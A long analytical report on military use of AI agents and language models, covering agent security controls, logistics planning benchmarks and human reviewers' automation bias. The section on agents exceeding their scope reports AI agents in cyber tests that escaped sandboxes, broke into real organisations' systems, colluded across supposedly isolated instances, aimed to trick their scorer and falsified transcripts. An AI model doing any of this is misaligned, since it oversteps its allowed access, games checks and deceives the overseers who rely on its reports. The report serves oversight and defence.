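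A logistics officer needs a model that can read maintenance, supply and deployment data in the same session to send the gearboxes to the right company. Instead of blocking that combination, administrators would do better to allow the question only on a network cleared for the answer, even if every source could sit on a less secure one, and only for staff who need it. Before connecting a new source, they could also ask the model the questions an enemy would ask and check what it reveals.

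Brandon Dixon, of the security company Ent, argued at the event MeriTalk covered that controls must work close enough to the task to interrupt a risky action as it happens. That matters more with an agent, which could compile the list and then send it somewhere. If an opponent managed a prompt injection, the agent would steal and combine the documents for him.

### When agents exceeded their scope without an attacker

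In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into the computers of other organisations, which nobody had told them to attack. Both companies were testing their models' full ability to carry out cyber-attacks, so they had switched off some safeguards. None of this testing was part of a military deployment.

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents began getting round those controls on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents gained the equivalent of administrator control over one of the company's computing clusters and downloaded four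 private code repositories.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour over six days at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the review did not cover its safeguards. An unreleased research model did most of the agents' work. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributed about 5 per cent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

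Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet those made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to join the board. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

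OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents got out again by a different route. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these signs as missed or not acted on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

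OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. At least two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

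The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged this in its written reasoning in all four of its runs but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated. An internal test model stopped when it found that a system it had already broken into was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but rightly adds that three isolated incidents can't establish this.

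Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, an organisation running 1,000 tasks a day would have an incident roughly every three and a half weeks. The rate should not be applied to armed forces, because these agents had been told to attack something and lacked the usual safeguards, whereas an agent that orders spare parts has the safeguards and no instruction to attack. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so these two events were not isolated.

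The conditions behind the Hugging Face incident may matter more to armed forces than how often such incidents happen. The agents had impossible tasks, plenty of time and access to a shared service they could misuse. In war, tasks often become impossible partway through, for example when the link to a depot fails or a database stops responding. An agent told to complete a supply request might then try another unit's log-in. There is no public evidence that a military agent has done this. An armed force could test for it easily by giving its agents tasks that can't be done and counting how often they stop and report the problem.

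### Limits on agents and what they cost

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. It says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, helped write it. Yet the Pentagon has been rolling out agent tools on GenAI.mil since December 2025, and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the rollout a "tremendous success", according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026). The portal may hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive by definition, so any agent that handles it goes beyond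 the advice.

An agent should have only the permissions its task needs. The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to every file. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs, which narrower permissions would have prevented.

The guidance reports no measurements, so the best evidence is what happened without such limits. OpenAI had given many agents the same log-in for a shared software store, which let them build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Tightening access takes a lot of staff time. In a wider security drive that began in April, before the incidents came to light,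 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

**Separating reading from acting.** David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. He credits the rule to a discussion between two software specialists. The rule is very restrictive for network defence, because attackers write part of what appears in the logs. Under it, an agent that reads the logs should have no power over the network, since attackers are meant to have none.

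The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest giving separate agents the roles of "Reader" and "Actuator". In a military network, the reader could read a log and fill in a form with fixed choices, such as the computer's number and the type of alert. Ordinary software would check the form, and the actuator would never see the log. An attacker might trick the reader into naming the wrong computer, so a list of off-limits systems would still be necessary. The form would also leave out unusual details that don't fit its choices. None of these sources measures how much protection the separation gives.

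Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false. This change takes almost no effort. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. However, OpenAI tested its own models after the event and did not give the starting rate. If half of all runs had gone wrong before, a hundredfold cut would still leave one in 200. Instructions are also text in the model's input, so a prompt injection may override them.

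The joint guidance proposes that several agents agree before a moderately risky action, and that a human also approve a high-risk one. OpenAI found that a second model reviewing the agents' requests would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. A single missed action could still delete a medical database, so approval works best alongside permissions that make such an action impossible.

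Human reviewers have a discouraging record of catching errors. OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test continue, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Its staff are now also expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A military network could adopt the same rule, but a false alarm that staff couldn't disprove in time would then switch off part of the defence during an attack.

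**Independent logs.** Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. Greenblatt describes these as small tests that were easy to notice, and the reviewers saw no successful change to the original records that the transcripts came from. Still, investigators need a record that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as one made by the network equipment. The joint guidance says that agents should have no write access to logs.

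Reviewing such records is harder than storing them. According to the guidance, agents' logs are huge and often repetitive. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A unit with two analysts would have to decide in advance which events a person must review, such as refused requests and changes to permissions.

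**Tested fallback procedures.** The guidance recommends that agents stop and call a human when they are uncertain, and that operators be able to restore an earlier working version. Shutting agents down can take days. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but then found another version to shut down on 29 July.

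A software company can usually pause an agent without endangering anyone, but a pause may leave alerts unread in a headquarters under cyber-attack, or leave a doctor in a field hospital without a summary of the patient's history. Staff therefore have to be able to do the work without the agent, yet they lose practice while it does the work. A unit could test this by switching the agent off without warning for a day during an exercise, then measuring how much slower the staff worked and how many mistakes they made.

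## Can a language model plan military supply and transport?

A supply plan can fail even when nobody has tampered with its data, because one wrong early assumption carries through to every later figure. Military staffs work out these figures in a logistics estimate, which covers what a force will need, whether the supplies exist, and whether they can arrive in time. A language model can do some of this work well, and it can operate the database, calculator or optimisation program needed for the rest.

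### The logistics estimate, step by step

Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, who work for the US Army, describe this kind of planning as a chain of inference in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A vehicle needs an operator and fuel before it can move. The fuel it needs depends on distance and terrain, and its travel time depends on distance and speed. The table divides the chain into eight steps and suggests a source for each answer.

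| Step | What the staff must find out | What should supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Which units and vehicles are going | A language model reads the order, and a database confirms the numbers |
| Activity | How far, for how many hours a day, for how many days | A language model extracts what the order states, and a planner supplies the rest |
| Consumption | Litres per hour, meals per person, shells per gun | A database of approved rates |
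| Stocks | What each depot holds, and when somebody last counted it | The supply database |
| Transport | How many lorries and drivers are free, and what they can carry | A database and a calculator |
| Routes | Which roads, bridges and ports can take the load | Mapping software, with a language model searching reports for recent damage |
| Losses | What share of the loads will not arrive | Intelligence officers' judgment, then a calculator or simulation |
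| Timing | Whether each load arrives before the unit runs out | An optimisation program |

The language model is used only for steps that involve text. For example, it might turn an order for a battalion to hold a crossing until relieved into numbers of vehicles, hours and days. Language models can often multiply correctly, but a calculator does so every time and costs almost nothing.

### A fuel plan with one wrong assumption

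Take an invented force of 40 vehicles, each burning 150 litres an hour for 12 hours a day. Ignoring whatever is in their tanks at the start, three days of operations need

$$40 \times 150 \times 12 \times 3 = 216{,}000 \text{ litres}$$

or 22 tanker loads of 10,000 litres.

Suppose the order doesn't state the daily running time, and the model assumes eight hours. The requirement falls to 144,000 litres, and the model plans 15 loads. It might write that these cover the whole operation and leave a reserve of 6,000 litres, which is correct if the vehicles run for eight hours a day.

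They actually run for 12 hours a day and burn 6,000 litres an hour between them, so the 150,000 litres last 25 hours. The force uses 24 of those hours in the first two days and stops after one hour of running on the third, with the supposed reserve gone.

An officer who checked the multiplication, the tanker size and the number of vehicles would find nothing wrong. A reader can spot the mistake only if the plan states the eight hours and they know how the force intends to operate.

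### Connecting the model to other programs

In a combined design, the language model reads the order and fills in a form with the number of vehicles, hours and days. Ordinary software looks up the consumption rate and the stocks, and a calculator works out the requirement. An optimisation program, or solver, then selects which depot supplies which unit, and the language model writes up the result.

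A solver searches for the best plan that obeys a set of written rules. In the simplest version, let $x_{ij}$ be the litres sent from depot $i$ to unit $j$, and $c_{ij}$ the cost of moving each litre, measured in money, hours or risk. Depot $i$ holds $s_i$ litres and unit $j$ needs $d_j$. The solver finds the amounts that

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le s_i, \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \ge d_j, \quad x_{ij} \ge 0$$

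The first rule stops a depot from sending more than it has, and the second ensures that every unit gets enough. For a problem like this, a solver can prove that no cheaper plan exists, or that no plan can satisfy the rules. A language model working alone offers no such guarantee and may present a plan as valid even when none can satisfy the rules.

The guarantee covers only the problem the solver receives. If the language model passes on a requirement based on eight hours, the solver produces a lowest-cost plan that delivers too little fuel. If the model overlooks a line about a bridge that can't carry a loaded tanker, the solver may route the whole convoy over it. If the model enters a consumption rate in US gallons as litres, the force receives about a quarter of the fuel it needs. The model can also misstate a correct answer in its summary.

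Most of these errors enter through the form, so the staff should check it before the solver runs. Software could show each entry beside the sentence of the military order it came from, and mark entries with no such sentence as assumptions. In the fuel example, a planner would need only seconds to correct "8 hours a day, assumed". The software could also reject a consumption rate far outside the normal range for that vehicle.

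The written explanation of a plan also needs to be based on the calculation behind it. Hawkins and his colleagues recall an officer at an Army workshop who worried about recommending a machine's plan to his commander without being able to say why it was best. A language model will give reasons if asked, but they may be another hallucination, according to the Modern War Institute article. A solver can report which limit constrained the plan, such as a shortage of tankers at one depot, and the model can explain that in plain English.

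The US Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, has had some of the parts for such a design. Tradewinds, a Pentagon purchasing site, listed it as an early prototype that can search uploaded documents, answer questions about a spreadsheet and call user-defined tools. An Army article, *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, says that CamoGPT can also optimise convoy routes and cut fuel consumption. This claim describes a possible use, not a test result, and its truth depends on the tools behind the chatbot. The version of the article from the Center for Army Lessons Learned says that a subject expert must review and validate the chatbot's answers.

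### Tests on planning problems

Language models have become much better at formal planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems based on an international planning competition. Each problem listed the objects, the permitted actions and the goal in a formal language. A simple problem might involve a lorry, a package and two cities joined by a road. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

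GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini did worse than the best conventional program on the two sets of problems closest to logistics. On Transport, Gemini solved 30 of 45 problems, against 33 for the best conventional program. This gap may be due to chance, because Gemini solved 34 when the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. On Rovers, in which vehicles carry out a set of tasks, Gemini solved 16 against 34, a gap too large to dismiss as chance.

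Corrêa and colleagues left out problems that involve quantities or durations, and they accepted any valid plan, however long. Military supply planners have to track quantities such as fuel, allow for the time convoys take, and use scarce lorries efficiently. The conventional programs typically solved a problem within seconds on one processor core, while the models needed large computing clusters. A headquarters that runs on a generator and has an unreliable link would have good reason to prefer the conventional program once somebody has written the problem down formally.

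Connecting a language model to a formal planning program often helps. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared models with and without such a program on an easier benchmark that includes logistics problems. With the planner, GPT-5-mini's average success rate rose from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets with the planner and did much worse without it. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent either way. A planner may therefore be most useful to a unit that can run only a small model, though the GPT-5.4 result suggests that some large models need one too.

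All these problems come with the facts already stated. *PlanningBench* (2026) requires a plan that uses everything in a longer description, and counts a task as solved only if the whole plan works. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 63.17 per cent of the tasks, although its average score with partial credit was 92.35. *PlanningBench* found that plans often failed because their parts did not fit together, not because the model misunderstood the task. The fuel plan would also score well on partial credit, since only one of its inputs was wrong.

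The newest test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to real staff work. A team mostly from the company Scale AI wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Twenty models had to produce a mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. A language model then marked the analyses against 1,257 requirements that experts had written.

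The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements stated outright in a single document, but only 33 per cent of those the model had to infer. On the analysis of forces and resources, the part most like a logistics estimate, they met 41 per cent. Six in ten failures were omissions. In one case, a table listed seven partner governments, but the brief had only "willing regional partners". A logistician couldn't tell from that phrase whose ports and airfields were available, and so couldn't plan from it.

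Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so a human staff might have scored no better than 62 per cent. The planners who checked the marking often disagreed with one another, and a 3,000-word limit forced models to leave some things out. Removing the limit raised scores, but not enough to close the gap. More reasoning didn't close it either, and changed a model's score by at most 0.08 out of 1.

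### The Pentagon's single-blind comparison

The closest thing to a controlled trial in military logistics took place in March 2024, during the ninth Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE 9). The Pentagon ran these experiments about every 90 days to test data and decision software with serving personnel. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the series, described the test a week later at a public event hosted by the think tank CSIS, which published the transcript as *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024).

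Logistics staff from several combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field, had very little time to choose a means of transport for supplies and recommend a route. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, so that they could check for hallucinations. The others did the same job without it.

Strohmeyer called the test single-blind, which meant, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans*, that the assessors did not know which team had used AI. That would have been a sensible precaution, because an assessor who expects AI to do well may mark its plans generously. Strohmeyer did not explain the term or say who the assessors were.

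Gregory Allen, the host, asked how helpful the tool had been. Strohmeyer replied that generative AI was proving valuable "for certain use cases", and that it was neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box. His examples were using public information to find changes to a road network and writing first drafts for a commander. Neither example shows which team produced the better transport plans. The article's summary, that the supply officers saw "huge potential", is stronger than anything he said about the comparison.

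The Pentagon never released the scores, the marking scheme, the number of participants, the time each team took, the errors in the plans or the name of the tool. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI team won, or whether it won by enough to rule out luck.

The tool was almost certainly a language model. Allen twice called it one, and Strohmeyer did not correct him when he replied. Strohmeyer also compared one version to a ChatGPT with access to classified data. Federal News Network (2024) described the test as an example of how GIDE let the Pentagon experiment with language models. Earlier slides from Task Force Lima (2023) listed "LLM Experiments Across DoD" for December 2023 to March 2024. The model is now more than two years old, so even the full results would be weak evidence about current models.

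### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published figures on planning tools, but for battle management rather than supply and transport. Battle management covers tasks such as planning air strikes and moving aircraft from a damaged base. It is also unclear how much the tools relied on language models, because the companies that built them are unnamed.

In the summer of 2025, the DASH 2 experiment in Las Vegas compared software with human teams. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The US Air Force said that the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is too many for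 a commander to read.

Only 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, although the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be unworkable, and a person or a system would have to identify them.

DASH 3 followed in September with participants from the US, Canada and the UK. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

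These figures compare the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance. Henley doesn't report the share of workable plans for the other six teams, how many plans the percentages cover, or who judged them. The conditions also favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, told Breaking Defense that the problems were deliberately outside people's normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Participants had about 20 pages to absorb beforehand and an hour to apply them under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

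The company behind the best tool had cleaned all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and converted the written material into a form its software could use. A supply staff would need somebody to do the same work and repeat it whenever the data changed. The simulation didn't include weather, which closes ports and washes out roads, so people added its effects by hand.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. The result is still encouraging for tasks with clean data and clear rules. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, but the software did not. A logistician who has to match dozens of vehicle types to fuel rates faces the same difficulty, although a database would solve it too.

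### Use in Korea and the Pacific

Major General William Taylor of the US Eighth Army in South Korea told reporters that he and his command regularly use AI. Particle.news' *U.S. Army General Says He Regularly Uses ChatGPT for Command Decision Support*, a summary of press coverage, says the uses include predictive analysis for logistics, weekly reports and models to improve decisions. A chatbot is well suited to the weekly reports. The predictive analysis may come from other software, and no published figures show whether it has reduced shortages.

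The 8th Theater Sustainment Command supplies Army forces over long distances in the Pacific. Defense One (2025) reported that its commander, Major General Gavin Gardner, said in May 2025 that "our ability to leverage AI today is terrible" and that his staff loved Excel. He wanted a system that would show stocks in real time and predict shortages well in advance. A year later, he said the command was using AI to make better-informed decisions about its supply chain, according to Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026). That description could apply to either a forecasting program or a language model.

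The staff's preference for Excel is not a major handicap in itself. A spreadsheet does the fuel calculation correctly and shows each assumption separately, which many chatbots fail to do. Its weakness is that someone has to keep the figures up to date.

### Old stock figures, enemy action and rare events

Many of those figures are rough measurements at first. Soldiers still measure the fuel in a tanker with a wooden stick, report their own maintenance hours and count stores by hand, according to the US Army's *Automating Reporting for Better AI*. The article proposes cheap sensors that would record fuel levels and the use of parts automatically. Until a unit has them, a model may be planning with figures that are days old. For example, a depot that held 40,000 litres on Tuesday and issues 8,000 a day has 16,000 left by Friday.

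In *MA-Bench*, models made 44 per cent of the mistakes that experts had listed for the step that sets out known facts. A typical mistake was to treat an unconfirmed report as certain. Software should therefore flag old stock figures itself, without relying on the language model to check their date and warn the planner.

This is harder in contested logistics, meaning supply and transport while an enemy attacks routes, depots and data. GIDE 9 also tested a network that kept a copy of the important data at every node, so that losing one node would not cut off the rest. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon later left some data nodes in the Pacific for real use after an exercise in April 2025. A headquarters that loses contact can continue planning from its own copy, but that copy becomes more outdated the longer contact is lost. An enemy may also falsify the figures, and a copy would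 preserve the false ones.

Enemy action changes the requirement as well as the deliveries. Suppose that each tanker in the fuel example has a one in ten chance of being destroyed on the way. Sending 25 loads would deliver 22.5 on average, which looks like enough. But if the losses are independent, the chance that at least 22 arrive is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.1^k \, 0.9^{25-k} \approx 0.76$$

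so the force would run short about one time in four. It would take 27 loads to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Real losses are rarely independent, because one ambush can destroy a whole convoy, so the planner also needs to spread the loads over several routes and departure times. A simulation can compare such plans, while a language model can set up the runs and describe the results.

The US Army is developing software to plan supply and transport. One system simulates enemy actions and shows how demand for fuel, ammunition, repairs and medical support would change, according to a summary in Briefly's *New US Army software predicts ammo and fuel needs*. The Army has also signed a contract for contested-logistics software for III Armored Corps, according to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software*.

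Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how much a supply plan depends on its starting assumptions. In *Smart Logistics*, an article for the US Army's sustainment journal, Tilley (2024) attributes the early supply failures to inaccurate projections and an expectation of winning within days. Without rail support inside Ukraine, Russian lorries couldn't bring fuel and ammunition forward quickly enough. A solver told to supply a campaign of a few days would have produced a plan that was efficient for a short campaign but unsuited to the longer war that followed.

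Rare events also leave forecasting programs with little past data to learn from. In DVIDS's *Continuous transformation and sustainment*, Gardner gave the example of a typhoon. The sudden need for meals would use up the 45 days of supplies his command holds forward, and he would need replacements as soon as the first case was issued. A forecast based on ordinary months would miss this surge in demand. A language model has been trained on text about typhoons, so it could remind a planner to ask for water purification and generators, but it has no sound basis for estimating the quantities.

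*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from past wars, warns that a model that does well in the cloud with perfect information may fail badly on portable hardware in combat. Its scenarios concern fighting rather than supply, but a forward logistics unit would face the same limits on computing and information.

### Hours saved and errors found late

Language models could save planning staff a lot of time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that a planning team needs a week or more to write a mission analysis, and that a model can draft one in minutes. Strohmeyer spoke of "hundreds and hundreds of hours", but he meant the general work of gathering information for commanders and was not reporting a measured saving. No public source gives the hours a language model has saved in military supply planning, or how many of its plans staff had to correct.

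The harm a planning mistake does depends mostly on when somebody finds it. In the fuel example, a planner who questions the eight-hour figure before departure changes one number. By the first evening, the force has burned 72,000 litres instead of the planned 48,000, which leaves enough for 13 hours of running. Anyone who compares the two figures that evening has all of the second day to bring up seven more loads. If nobody compares them until the third morning, the minutes the model saved on the original plan no longer matter, because 40 vehicles are about to stop, perhaps within range of the enemy, and the extra tankers may need an escort that is busy elsewhere.

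Padding every plan can put more people at risk. If the model had assumed 16 hours a day, the plan would have called for 29 loads, and seven more tanker crews than necessary would have driven a dangerous road.

A staff could reasonably use a model to collect documents, fill in the form and write the order, then use some of the time saved to check the assumptions. The staff should list its own needs before reading the model's draft, because omissions are hard to spot by reading a draft, and busy staff may trust one that looks complete. Comparing actual consumption with the plan every evening would catch many of the remaining errors in time, such as those in fuel, which vehicles burn every day. It would not reveal that the plan had left out bridging equipment, because nobody needs that until the force reaches a river.

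## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces and hospitals rely on human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, but many reviewers have nothing to compare its output with. A planner can avoid this by listing a force's needs before opening the model's draft. In experiments, doctors, officer cadets and civilians have accepted wrong advice from AI often enough to matter. People also reject correct advice, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

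### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a nurse has to approve an AI-written summary of a soldier's medical history before an operation, and the summary leaves out an allergy to penicillin. To catch the omission, she needs time to open the full record. With 200 summaries in an eight-hour shift, she has 2.4 minutes for each. She needs information that did not come from the model, such as the record or the patient's own account, and the skill to recognise that the planned antibiotic is a penicillin. She needs the authority to delay the operation, which an impatient surgeon may not respect even if the rules grant it. She also needs a reason to check, and she has less reason after seeing 50 correct summaries in a row.

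Lacking just one of these can be enough to let an error through. An experienced quartermaster with plenty of time still can't spot a false stock figure if he has only the model's report. AI may put more reviewers in this position. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes commanders and staffs spending less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. But an officer who receives a finished table misses what he could have learned by phoning the depots for their figures, such as that one of them sounded unsure.

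### Checking before, during and after

A person can approve each output before it takes effect, as a doctor does with an AI scribe's note. This gives the reviewer a chance to prevent every error, but each output adds to the reviewer's work.

A person can supervise many processes at once and step in when something looks wrong. A soldier watching 20 agents that each take 30 actions an hour would have six seconds to review each action. In practice, he would watch a screen that flags unusual events, so he would mainly catch the errors that the screen's designers expected.

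An auditor examines a sample of notes after they are signed, which is too late to protect those patients, but can spend an hour on one note and compare it with the recording, if one still exists. If 2 per cent of signed notes contain an error, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Repeated audits also show whether errors are becoming more common, which a reviewer approving drafts one at a time can't easily tell.

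### How a better model can leave as many errors

The share of outputs that are still wrong after review depends on the model's error rate, $e$, and the share of errors that reviewers catch, $c$:

$$\text{errors that get through} = e \times (1 - c)$$

In an invented example, 5 per cent of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, so 2 per cent of drafts go out wrong. If a better model makes errors in only 2.5 per cent of drafts, but its reviewers relax and catch 20 per cent of them, 2 per cent of drafts still go out wrong. The table, whose figures are also invented, applies these rates to 1,000 drafts at three minutes' review each and adds a third case in which the reviewers stay alert.

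| | Older model | Better model, relaxed reviewers | Better model, alert reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Review time per error caught | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The last row helps explain why reviewers might check less carefully. A reviewer who works ten hours to find one mistake, and the commander who pays for that work, may reasonably wonder whether the checking is worthwhile.

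Some evidence suggests that people become less vigilant as a machine becomes more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the direction of the change in the table but not its size. A real improvement in a model could easily outweigh the loss of vigilance.

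Reviewers can also add mistakes. If they wrongly change 1 per cent of the better model's 975 correct drafts, they create about ten new errors, cancelling two-thirds of the good done by the alert reviewers.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Counting how often people agree with the machine isn't enough to measure it, since agreeing with correct advice is sensible. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. In those cases, it defines over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they refuse.

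*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment in a national-security setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

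People with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The figure was 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest, and a changed answer could be either a correction or a mistake.

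In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

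This is encouraging for armed forces, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The statistical comparison allows for this, but the civilians had also taken part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The task also covered only one kind of error. It left out cases where people fail to act because the AI gave no warning, which is how a missed intrusion or an omitted allergy causes harm.

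The clearest evidence on language models comes from civilian doctors in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

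Doctors with error-free AI advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost roughly 23 to 28 points on each of those cases. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, could consult other references and did not have to use the AI. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

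Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether doctors with a flawed model do worse than doctors with none. Half of the recommendations one group received were wrong, a far higher share than a hospital would tolerate, so the trial is a poor guide to how much harm a real product would do. But that error rate gave the doctors more reason for suspicion than a good product would, and the errors still lowered their scores.

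Security analysts worry about over-reliance too. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), practitioners ranked it above hallucination as a concern, and one argued for tuning models towards false alarms because missing an attack is far worse. The study proposes comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model, but doesn't run that experiment. The field study at a university security centre can't replace it because, as Banstola and colleagues point out, the agent's reasoning influenced the analysts who used it, so they weren't independent judges of its accuracy.

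### Turning down good advice

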